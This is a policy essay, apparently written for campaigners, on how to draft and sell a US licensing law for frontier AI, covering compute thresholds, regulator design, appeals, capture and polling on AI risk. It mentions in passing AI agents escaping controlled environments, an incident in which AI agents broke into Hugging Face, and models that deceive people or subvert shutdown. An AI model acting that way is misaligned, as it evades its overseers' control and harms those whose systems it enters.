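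The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) contains a strict licensing scheme alongside its better-known ban. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, takes the scheme's main terms from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. The scheme covers "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations (single steps of arithmetic). A pause on these systems would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

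The charter is a licence for the company. Developers would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. Tom's Guide adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

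Accounts of the bill differ on how it treats dangerous capabilities. Roll Call reports a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for officials to watch. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, which came out before the bill, describes the agency supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Researchers have repeatedly caught existing models deceiving people in tests, so a flat ban on that capacity could outlaw much of what is on sale, whereas a duty to remove it would let the developer keep working on the model.

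S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is a useful comparison. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in 2025. It directs the energy secretary to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI (full text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The threshold below comes from a summary by Congress Docket, and the tests and the fine come from Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

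| Decision | Sanders–Casar bill | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that build or sell systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | Companies that deploy systems trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Stage | Charter for the company, plan before development, approval before public deployment | Before deployment |
| Evidence | Plans, inspections and compliance with rules that the department would write | Government tests, including adversarial and blind ones, and outside assessments |
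| Body | New cabinet department with an expert advisory board | Department of Energy |
| Who can move the threshold | Reportedly the secretary | The secretary, if Congress approves |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison, loss of the charter, forfeiture of assets | At least $1 million for each day of violation |
| Expiry | None reported | Seven years |

S. 2938 is closer to compulsory testing than to licensing, but a licensing campaign could borrow two limits it places on officials: the expiry date and Congress's control over the threshold.

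### How a compute threshold works

The 10^25 line is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Its great advantage is that a developer can tell before training whether it needs a licence. For most language models the usual estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and training takes about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust it.

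Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold of 10^25. A model with 200 billion parameters takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations and exceeds it. At this amount of data, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those should go into the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, it needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. If a regulator counted all the parameters, the estimate would be 18 times as large and the model would need a licence. The bill or its first set of rules therefore has to state the counting method. It should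 also state whether to count later fine-tuning and the computation used to produce artificial training data.

Compute thresholds also go out of date. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, or falling almost threefold a year. At a threefold rate, a capability that now takes 10^25 operations would take 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and about 1.1 × 10^24 after two, which is enough to train a model of only 12 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 roughly fits the trend. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and DeepSeek produced a generally stronger model 21 months later with about a sixth of that. Nobody knows whether the rate will hold, but by 2029 a threshold that Congress fixed in 2027 could miss many of the models it was meant to cover.

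How the regulator should adjust the threshold depends on what the licence is for. If the danger lies in a particular capability, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, the regulator has to lower the threshold as that capability gets cheaper to develop. If the danger lies in systems more powerful than anyone has yet studied, the regulator can raise the threshold as experience with older systems accumulates. The statute should therefore state the threshold's purpose as well as the number, because otherwise a secretary could move the threshold in either direction and defend the choice.

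The evidence that the Sanders–Casar bill lets the secretary change what counts as "advanced" AI is fairly weak. Wilkins reports that the secretary would have total authority to define the term and that the threshold could change as the technology did. He links to the House text but gets the bill's name slightly wrong, and neither Roll Call nor the Associated Press mentions this power. A campaigner who intends to defend the power should first read the clause in the bill.

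Some such power is sensible given the arithmetic, but an official who can lower the threshold tenfold alone can turn lawful work into a crime. S. 2938 requires Congress to approve a new definition, which is safe but slow, and Congress might never vote. The European Union's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, above which officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The European Commission can change the figure unless the Parliament or the member states object, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't pose the risk. An American draft could let the secretary change the threshold by at most a factor of three each year, after public notice, and send larger changes to Congress. That limit would just keep pace with the estimated gains in efficiency.

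### Capability and company size

A compute threshold regulates computing power because it is easier to measure than the danger a model poses. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from 30 November, proposes measuring capability instead. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor the model.

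OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ" and uses alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It equals e raised to the average of −ln p over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

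Unlike most capability test scores, perplexity is something developers can forecast fairly well from the size of a planned training run, so a licensing regulator could use it before the model exists. However, the score depends on the test text and on how the developer divides text into tokens. It also falls if the test text has leaked into the training data, and it is a poor guide to what a model can do once the developer has trained it to reason at length or to use tools. A regulator would need its own secret test text, a fixed method and separate tests for dangerous skills. OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will take some judgement, which is a drawback in a rule that decides whether a company has committed a crime.

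Company size is the easiest thing to check. California's frontier AI law of 2025 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares start-ups. But a start-up can be dangerous before it has any customers. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had no product when investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 to regulate companies rather than models, with spending on AI research as a possible trigger. That would cover a well-funded laboratory without revenue, though a subsidiary or a state-backed project could still report spending below the threshold.

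Regulators could also start by registering large data centres. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), a Senate bill, defined a covered data centre as one able to perform 10^20 operations a second, with fast links between its machines. At full theoretical speed, a centre at that threshold would reach 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. Data centres of this size are few and hard to hide, so a register would help a regulator find developers who had not applied for a licence, although it wouldn't reveal what anyone was training.

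These measures work best in different parts of a statute. A compute or spending threshold can determine who must apply, because companies need to know that in advance. Capability tests can determine whether the regulator approves the system, since an expensive model may be harmless. Company size is useful for setting fees and the amount of paperwork. A draft that uses one measure for all three purposes will exempt some dangerous systems or burden harmless ones, and opponents will quickly find examples.

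### When developers must apply, and with what evidence

Before training, there is no model to test, so the regulator can only examine the developer's plan: how much computation it will use, how it will protect the model from theft, what it expects the model to be able to do, when it will stop to run tests, and which results would make it abandon the run. After training, officials can test the model itself. Legisletter lists the kinds of tests in S. 2938, which include classified evaluations, formal reports to the developer, and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards that are at least as determined as those of real attackers.

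Companies use their best models internally before selling them, including to build the next model, and a licence that applies only at public release would miss this use. It also couldn't prevent a model from escaping during testing. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to fast-track AI oversight bills, citing cases in which AI agents had escaped controlled environments. A draft should therefore require approval before a company gives a new model access to the internet or uses it for AI research, even if no customer will ever use it.

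The hardest clause to write is the standard of proof. If developers have to prove that a system is safe, a strict regulator can refuse everything, because nobody knows how to do that. If officials have to prove that it is dangerous, they will approve systems that nobody understands. A workable draft would list the dangers the developer has to address, name the kinds of evidence it must provide for each, and let the regulator refuse a licence if specified evidence is missing or the system fails a specified test. This would still leave room for judgement, but a refused company could see what it had to fix.

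### Body, deadline, appeal and expiry

Sanders and Casar want a cabinet department, which would have status and its own budget. But the president could fire its secretary at will, so the design is open to Juan Londoño's objection about governments punishing companies they are fighting. An independent commission with members from both parties would be less open to this abuse, although the Supreme Court has weakened the legal protection of such bodies since 2020. Commissions can also stall, as the Federal Election Commission did when it lacked enough members to take formal decisions for most of the time between September 2019 and December 2020.

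Opponents of any new body can cite the Carolina Principles, issued by the G20 in September 2026, which favour existing regulators, according to Forkast. Using an existing department would be quicker, but many departments have a duty to promote the industry they would be restraining. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought it put promotion ahead of regulation.

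The choice of body matters even more in the Sanders–Casar bill because the pause lasts until the department is "fully staffed". After Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau took a year to open. Senators who wanted to weaken it then blocked the confirmation of a permanent director until July 2013. Since November 2013 a simple majority has been able to end debate on such nominations, so a minority can no longer block them alone. But a Senate majority could still extend an AI pause by never holding the vote, and a president could extend it by nominating nobody. A president who disliked the pause could end it early by appointing a compliant secretary, declaring the department fully staffed and issuing weak rules. Sponsors who want a pause of a certain length would do better to write a date into the bill and define the minimum rules that must exist before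 the pause can end.

The accounts of the bill by Roll Call, Tom's Guide and the Associated Press don't mention deadlines or appeals. If a licensing statute doesn't cover them, the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, provides some default rules. It requires an agency to decide on a licence within a reasonable time, and usually to give notice and a chance to comply before taking one away. It also lets a court order a decision after unreasonable delay. But a "reasonable" time can be years, long enough for several generations of AI models to be developed.

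A proposal that sets a fixed deadline for licensing decisions needs a rule for what happens when officials miss it. Automatic approval means an understaffed office will approve its hardest cases without finishing the review, while automatic refusal lets a hostile official block a company by doing nothing. American merger law allows companies to go ahead after a waiting period unless the government acts, and Dario Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could work similarly. Deadlines can also lead to hasty decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that medicines approved just before the regulator's deadline later had more safety problems than others, though the regulator's staff disputed the analysis. One compromise is to let the regulator extend the deadline once, with published reasons, and let the developer go straight to court if the extension ends without a decision.

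Free-speech law may require a licensing scheme to set a deadline for decisions and offer a fast appeal, and including both would do the campaign little harm. The Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a film censor must decide within a short fixed period and that the film's distributor must have prompt access to a court. A federal appeals panel treated encryption code as protected speech in 1999, but the court later withdrew that ruling. If judges decided that publishing a model was speech, they would probably strike down a licence without a deadline or a fast appeal.

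Appeals should also be open to people who think the regulator approved something dangerous, because officials will learn to avoid refusals if only refusals are challenged in court. A refused company ordinarily has good reason to sue, but a member of the public may struggle to show the personal injury that federal courts require.

The seven-year expiry in S. 2938 would make Congress look again at a fast-changing technology, and it may reassure wavering members. But opponents would only need to block renewal, which is much easier than repealing a law. A draft could let the threshold and the detailed rules expire but keep the basic duty to hold a licence.

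The penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill go well beyond what most companies face elsewhere. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares the 20-year maximum prison sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and says the bill also includes a "corporate death penalty." Wilkins also reports ten-year bans on individuals working in the industry. According to Tom's Guide, prison is for decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who act recklessly, so an honest miscount should not send anyone to jail. Fines alone might deter too little. The minimum fine in S. 2938 comes to $365 million over a year, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would take in within a week. The regulator's power to stop a training run probably matters more than prison or fines, because it can be used before the damage is done.

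### Approvals without rules

In June 2026 the US government showed how approvals work without these clauses. Anthropic's two models were suspended and GPT-5.6 was delayed, and in practice both companies were waiting for officials to let them proceed. Officially, neither the suspension nor the delay was a licensing decision, since Trump's review scheme was voluntary and Anthropic was complying with export controls.

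Dean Ball complained that nobody knew the criteria. He is not neutral, because he works for OpenAI, which had a release at stake. But he had also worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, so he was better placed than most people to find out what they were.

Export controls were an especially poor tool for the purpose because the main statute, from 2018, exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules on public notice and court review. A company that disagreed with officials therefore had little to appeal against and no obvious place to appeal.

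Opponents of licensing can fairly cite this episode as evidence of how officials behave when they have discretion over a few rich companies. But the officials had that discretion without any licensing law. A statute with published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and an appeal would have constrained them more. The episode doesn't show that the reviews made any model safer, and a campaign should not claim that it does.

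### "You can't define it"

Critics often argue that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to ban it. Sanders and Casar, who sponsored a bill to ban it, narrowed their own definition. Their summary from before the bill's introduction covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a later version, which covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". A system that only equalled people would no longer qualify under that part of the definition, but any system qualifies if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

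The new wording still leaves open which humans the system has to exceed. A model might beat the average adult at most written tasks but lose to a specialist at nearly all of them. The wording also doesn't settle how to count domains, or whether physical work is one. Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and a 20-year sentence will make judges look closely at the definition.

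Supporters reply that laws are full of terms such as "reasonable care", which regulators and courts define over time. This is a good defence of a licensing standard, because an uncertain developer can ask for a ruling before doing anything, but it works less well for a ban that applies without a prior ruling. A draft can therefore answer much of the objection by making it a crime to train above the threshold without a licence, and leaving the question of superintelligence to the licensing decision. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that the developer trained above the threshold and had no licence.

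Vague or sweeping wording also loses a campaign allies. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Someone in his position might well support a licence on its own but not as part of a permanent ban.

### Small firms, open models and a state that lacks experts

The compute threshold largely determines how much licensing would hurt small firms. Suppose a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and gets about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second from each. A training run of 10^25 operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs around $14 million. A run of 10^26 costs ten times as much. Staff, data and failed experiments add to the cost, but plenty of start-ups can raise $14 million. If the regulator lowered the threshold to 1.1 × 10^24 operations to keep up with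 efficiency gains, a run at the threshold would cost about $1.5 million, and some university groups would need a licence.

Sponsors who say that their bill affects only a few large companies should check how many developers its compute threshold covers. Epoch had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP by the middle of 2025. A higher threshold would spare small developers now, but dangerous systems that need less compute would escape licensing sooner. Fees that rise with revenue, free advice for first-time applicants and a short form for low-risk models would reduce the burden without changing the threshold. The 2024 data-centre bill stated that new requirements should not bar new entrants, but a statement of principle like that does little by itself.

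Open models are harder to accommodate because anyone can copy and modify published parameters, and no regulator can recall the copies. Withdrawing a licence after release achieves almost nothing, so the regulator has to decide beforehand. Critics fear that cautious officials would always refuse, which would leave the strongest models with a few companies and deprive independent researchers of models whose inner workings they can study. These are real drawbacks, though supporters can answer that most open models would fall below a sensible threshold. But efficiency gains will also bring dangerous capabilities below that threshold, where licensing offers no protection from them.

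*Governance of superintelligence* (OpenAI, 2023) proposed letting companies and open-source projects develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. An American draft could do the same and also protect people who adapt a model someone else has released. European Commission guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training computation. Without such a rule, a graduate student who makes minor changes to a large open model might need a federal licence.

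The state's lack of expertise is a more practical problem. The people who can judge a frontier model mostly work for frontier developers, which pay far more than the civil service. Without them, a department would either approve every application or refuse the ones it didn't understand. The usual remedies are exemptions from civil service pay scales, fees from applicants, and a duty on developers to supply evidence that outsiders can check. Access to the companies' systems, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, would help officials learn. The department also needs a realistic caseload, because a new office would learn more from reviewing five developers thoroughly than from reviewing fifty badly. This is another argument against starting with a low threshold.

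### Capture and the FINRA model

Regulatory capture happens when an industry controls the rule or regulator meant to restrain it. Critics have warned that AI licensing could lead to this since Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, because an established company can afford a licence and may welcome a rule that keeps out rivals. OpenAI's proposed exemption for smaller projects is weak evidence against this suspicion, as is support from some employees of leading AI companies for the Sanders–Casar bill, which would hurt those companies badly. The Associated Press quotes endorsements from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself.

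Motives are only part of the problem. A regulator can start out hostile to an industry and still come to depend on it for information, staff and future jobs. The US aviation regulator lacked the staff to certify the Boeing 737 MAX by itself, so it let Boeing's own employees do much of the work. Two of the planes then crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI officials would face a similar staff shortage, with a much newer technology to assess.

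Several clauses would make regulatory capture harder. The law can bar senior officials from working for a licensed company for some years after they leave the regulator. It can also require the regulator to publish reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and to keep the people who test a model separate from those who decide whether to approve it. The advisory board in the Sanders–Casar bill would provide independent scientific advice, but it needs its own rules on conflicts of interest, since many of the best-qualified candidates will own shares in AI companies.

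Another design would give much of the review to a private, industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Nearly all American brokers who deal with the public have to belong to FINRA and pay its fees. It writes rules, inspects firms, and fines or expels offenders. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals. An AI version could pay market salaries and hire quickly, which answers much of the objection about expertise. The president would also have less control over it than over a cabinet secretary.

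The comparison with FINRA fails because there are far fewer frontier AI developers than brokers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so hardly any of them can threaten its budget. If six frontier developers shared the cost of an AI reviewer equally, each would provide a sixth of its income, and all six would want quick approvals. Brokers also have some interest in catching a rival who cheats customers, because the scandal hurts them all. AI developers have a similar interest in preventing one another's accidents, but they may prefer a lenient reviewer if they all want to take the same risk.

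The law also limits this model. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't hold that much government power unsupervised. A private body reviewing AI would need supervision from a public agency with enough experts to challenge its decisions, so the state could not contract out all of the work.

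If a campaign must accept an industry-funded reviewer as a compromise, it should concentrate on who controls the money and the final decision. Congress can set compulsory fees by statute, so that no company can withhold payment from a reviewer that refuses to approve its model. The government can assign reviewers to models instead of letting developers choose their own. Developers should hold only a minority of seats on the reviewer's board, and the public agency should issue the licence itself after seeing the raw test results. A draft that lets developers choose the reviewer and shows the agency only a certificate would reproduce much of the arrangement that failed at Boeing.

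## Explaining the demand to the public

A legally sound licensing bill can still fail because voters don't care about it. A campaign's message can change whether people agree with the demand, how much the issue matters to them compared with others (its salience), and whether they act on it, such as by signing a petition or voting out an opponent. A message that changes one of these may not change the others. For example, someone can tell a pollster that AI frightens her but still choose her representative based on his record on rents.

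### Agreement is broad but easy to overstate

Most Americans already think AI companies are moving too quickly. In the September poll by AP and NORC, 64% said so, which is a typical result. In a survey that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found majorities for this view among Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities in both parties.

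The view that AI is moving too fast doesn't point to a particular policy, though. People may hold it because of deepfakes, electricity bills or their children's job prospects, and none of these worries leads directly to licensing. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to rapid development. But *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found little agreement on who should regulate AI. A licensing bill has to name a regulator, and that will probably lose it the support of some of those voters.

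GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that poll results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, choose the sample and time the survey. Some recent polls show how much framing may matter. The American figures below come from a single Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The British figures come from two separate polls, one of 1,928 adults in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* and one by Opinium in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

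| Poll | What respondents endorsed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, US, September 2026 | Safe development matters more than staying ahead of other countries | 73% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, US, September 2026 | Slowing AI development would be a good thing | 55% |
| Global Government Forum, UK, late 2025 | Companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down | 89% |
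| Opinium, UK, September 2026 | Pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards exist | 37% |
| Opinium, UK, September 2026 | Stop development altogether | 18% |

The same Americans answered both Reuters/Ipsos questions, so at least 18% of them put safety ahead of the race but did not say that slowing down would be good. That is about a quarter of the safety-first group. A campaign that quoted the 73% as support for a pause would be counting people who did not endorse even a slowdown. However, only 13% of respondents called slowing down bad, and the others who did not call it good were unsure or gave no answer. Many of the safety-first people who did not endorse a slowdown may therefore be open to persuasion.

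The British gap is larger, but wording explains only part of it. The polls were months apart, and one asked about products while the other asked about development. The 89% figure also comes from an agree-or-disagree statement. Survey respondents tend to agree with such statements, and few people want to defend products that might be unsafe. Assuming Opinium's respondents could choose only one answer, 55% wanted a pause or a full stop.

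None of these poll questions described a licence. A fair question would say that officials could refuse permission to train a model and that China might not have the same rule. Support would probably be lower than any headline figure, but a campaign should find that out before its opponents do.

The same caution applies to the Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points for its sample of 2,000 adults. That margin covers only chance differences in who ends up in the sample, not the effect of how a question is asked. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, two questions about much the same trade-off produced results 18 points apart.

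### AI competes with the cost of living

Campaigners who accept that the public agrees with them often conclude that their issue lacks salience. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that large majorities in America, Europe and Australia want more careful AI development but don't yet consider it extremely important. When Britain's statistics office asked in June about the important issues facing the country, people most often named the cost of living (88%), the health service (78%) and the economy (70%) (ONS, 2026).

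Attitudes in the United States appear to be changing. In 2026, AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears for the first time, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Fear that AI will harm the political process came third and fear that it will hurt the economy came seventh, both ahead of climate change. The university collected its data in the spring, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

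Fear is an imperfect measure of salience, since people can be very afraid of a world war without basing their vote on it. The survey is also awkward for a licensing campaign because the top fear, as in earlier years, was corrupt government officials. A campaigner explaining licensing to people with this fear should describe the limits on officials' power before being asked.

### What the message experiments found

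The most relevant trial is by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. Under its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, researchers would divide participants at random and show each group a different harm, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance or extinction. They would then ask participants what they intended to do and record whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

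*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports the results of a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British participants. The lab registered its plan for the trial in advance. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

The strongest harm scored exactly 100, which suggests that the index expresses every other harm as a share of it, so a score of 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. If the scores are relative, they rank the harms but don't show whether even the strongest one moved many people. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But the essay gives one figure for the whole sample, so it doesn't show that people who read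 about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction.

According to the essay, the score was low because people acted on harms that were already happening and that affected others, especially those they felt responsible for. Superintelligence at some unknown date isn't that kind of harm, unlike a data centre that drains a town's water. Anger was also the only emotion that predicted action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggest further reasons: people push away thoughts of their own death, they underestimate exponential change, and the idea of extinction has little connection to their daily lives.

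A simpler explanation is that many participants didn't believe the claim. If that was the main obstacle, the result may be out of date, because the trial took place before the break-in at Hugging Face in July and the warnings from Anthropic's staff in September. Repeating the trial today would help to settle this.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages, on 1,063 people. Messages about extinction again did worst, while those about jobs and children did best. In the British trial, however, jobs did much worse than the environment, so the two studies don't give campaigns a reliable ranking of the alternatives to extinction. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to interest the public in AI. The foundation also reported that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, another finding that critics of extinction messages cite.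 The case against these messages therefore has fewer independent sources than it seems to.

Talk of extinction doesn't seem to distract people from AI's present harms. Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, some of whom saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) reports that these headlines raised fear of catastrophe without reducing concern about bias or job losses. Participants remained more worried about the present harms. However, the experiments measured worry, which doesn't reliably lead to action. Job loss is often the first harm people mention in surveys, but it scored only 58 on the lab's index.

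*Effective AI Outreach* reports the most encouraging figures for extinction messages. In its author's pilot, people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risk, after which 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But participants were judging for themselves whether their views had changed, and they could easily guess which answer the author hoped for.

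### The case for leading with extinction, and the case against

PauseAI tells its volunteers to avoid "tactical self-censorship". Its *Communication Strategy* observes that some governance groups hide how worried they are to protect their credibility, and argues that if every group did this, nobody would be left to speak the truth. But it also asks volunteers to stress uncertainty and to avoid predicting that AI will take over.

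Being honest about the risk of extinction has practical advantages too. The leaders of a campaign for a halt have usually written about extinction already, and an opponent can find those articles in minutes. If the campaign has talked only about jobs, its supporters may feel tricked when the articles come out. The risk of extinction also explains why the demand is so large. Voters who have heard only about chatbots and homework will reasonably ask why the government must approve a training run before anyone has used the model.

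80,000 Hours adds that people decide which opinions are sensible partly by listening to friends and colleagues they trust. If everyone who is worried about extinction keeps quiet, the concern will continue to sound eccentric. A short experiment would miss this effect, because its participants read a text alone and never learn what their friends think.

Critics of opening with extinction risk can cite turnout as well as experiments. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. A march in San Francisco the next month drew at most a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

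The comparison is a bit unfair, since signing a petition takes much less effort than marching. ControlAI's *Sign our open statement* opens with the threat of extinction, asks for binding rules, and claims more than 200,000 supporters. But ControlAI can collect names from anywhere in the world, whereas the Pennsylvania signatures came from a dispute in one town, where officials had good reason to care about them.

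Extinction warnings may also change private behaviour more than political behaviour. Almost one in four Britons told Opinium that such warnings had made them use AI less or stop using it, LBC reported, but few of them probably wrote to their member of parliament about it.

Some people who dislike AI won't join a movement about extinction because they think the claim is false and advertises the companies' products as more powerful than they are. A more serious worry is that the message could encourage violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk and posted in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. One case doesn't show that the message caused the crime, but a group that warns the public that a few companies may kill everyone has to reject violence clearly and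 repeatedly.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. The founder's essay objects to opening with extinction when addressing the general public, but praises ControlAI for using it to win over more than a hundred parliamentarians. A legislator in a half-hour meeting has time to ask why anyone believes AI could cause extinction, but a person scrolling past an advertisement doesn't. A campaign can open with a more immediate concern and still give the risk of extinction as its real reason in the same leaflet. It would be dishonest to deny that reason or leave it out of everything the public sees.

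The Hugging Face break-in could be a better opening than extinction or jobs. It is recent, it had a victim, and it involved AI systems doing things their makers had not authorised, which is the danger licensing is supposed to reduce. It is also easier to believe than extinction. The next trial could test whether it makes people angry enough to act.

### Would worries about jobs or children lead to licensing?

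A campaign message can win broad support for a different law from the one the campaign wants. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a survey in eleven countries in which people considered different effects of AI on employment. Support for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when firms cut jobs without making any extra profit, and fell sharply when AI created jobs as well as cutting them. A campaign that presented licensing as a way to protect jobs could therefore lose these supporters if employment held up, even if the models were becoming more dangerous.

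Fears about job losses can also be addressed without licensing. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which 57% of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment. The survey also found support for retraining workers and for taxing firms that replace them, and neither policy would restrict which models a developer could train. About two-thirds of the public wanted AI closely regulated even if that slowed development, so some people with these fears may be open to licensing. But the survey can't show that they wanted regulation because of their fears about jobs.

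Worries about children have already produced laws, but those laws are mostly limited to protecting children. California regulated AI companion chatbots in 2025. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who wrote the testing bill S. 2938, also proposed banning such companions for minors. A developer could obey both measures by checking its customers' ages and still train a far more powerful model without anyone's permission.

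Supporters of messages about present harms reply that narrow laws can be broadened later. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the example of Molly Russell, a British teenager whose death a coroner linked partly to harmful material online. Her father's campaign helped shift the debate from bad content to bad design, and the Online Safety Act that followed covers much more than the original harm. Ministers have since extended it to AI chatbots. The essay argues that the same could happen with AI, because testing, incident reporting and independent oversight help against both present and extreme harms. It calls this overlap the least proven of its claims.

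The overlap exists for audits and reporting but is much weaker for licensing. The Online Safety Act regulates services that people already use. Parliament extended it to more services and harms, but officials still don't decide whether a company may build a product. California passed its frontier AI law in the same session as its chatbot law, but the timing doesn't show that concern about children helped the frontier law pass.

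A campaign can test whether a message raises support for licensing in particular before it spends much on advertising. It would show randomly chosen groups a message about jobs, children, extinction or an unrelated subject, then ask everyone whether they support a frontier licence, a retraining fund and age limits for chatbots. If the message about children raises support for age limits by ten points but support for a licence by only one, it suits a campaign for age limits better than one for licensing. The petition in Social Change Lab's trial asked for AI regulation in general, so its signatures don't show whether a message raised support for licensing or for other measures.

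Small samples would make such a test useless. To have four chances in five of detecting a difference between two groups, each needs roughly this many people:

people per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share who would support the measure without the message, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. With support at 55% and a difference of 5 points, each group needs 16 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 0.05², or about 1,600 people. Four groups would need about 6,300, nearly twice as many as took part in the whole British trial.

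### Who should deliver the message

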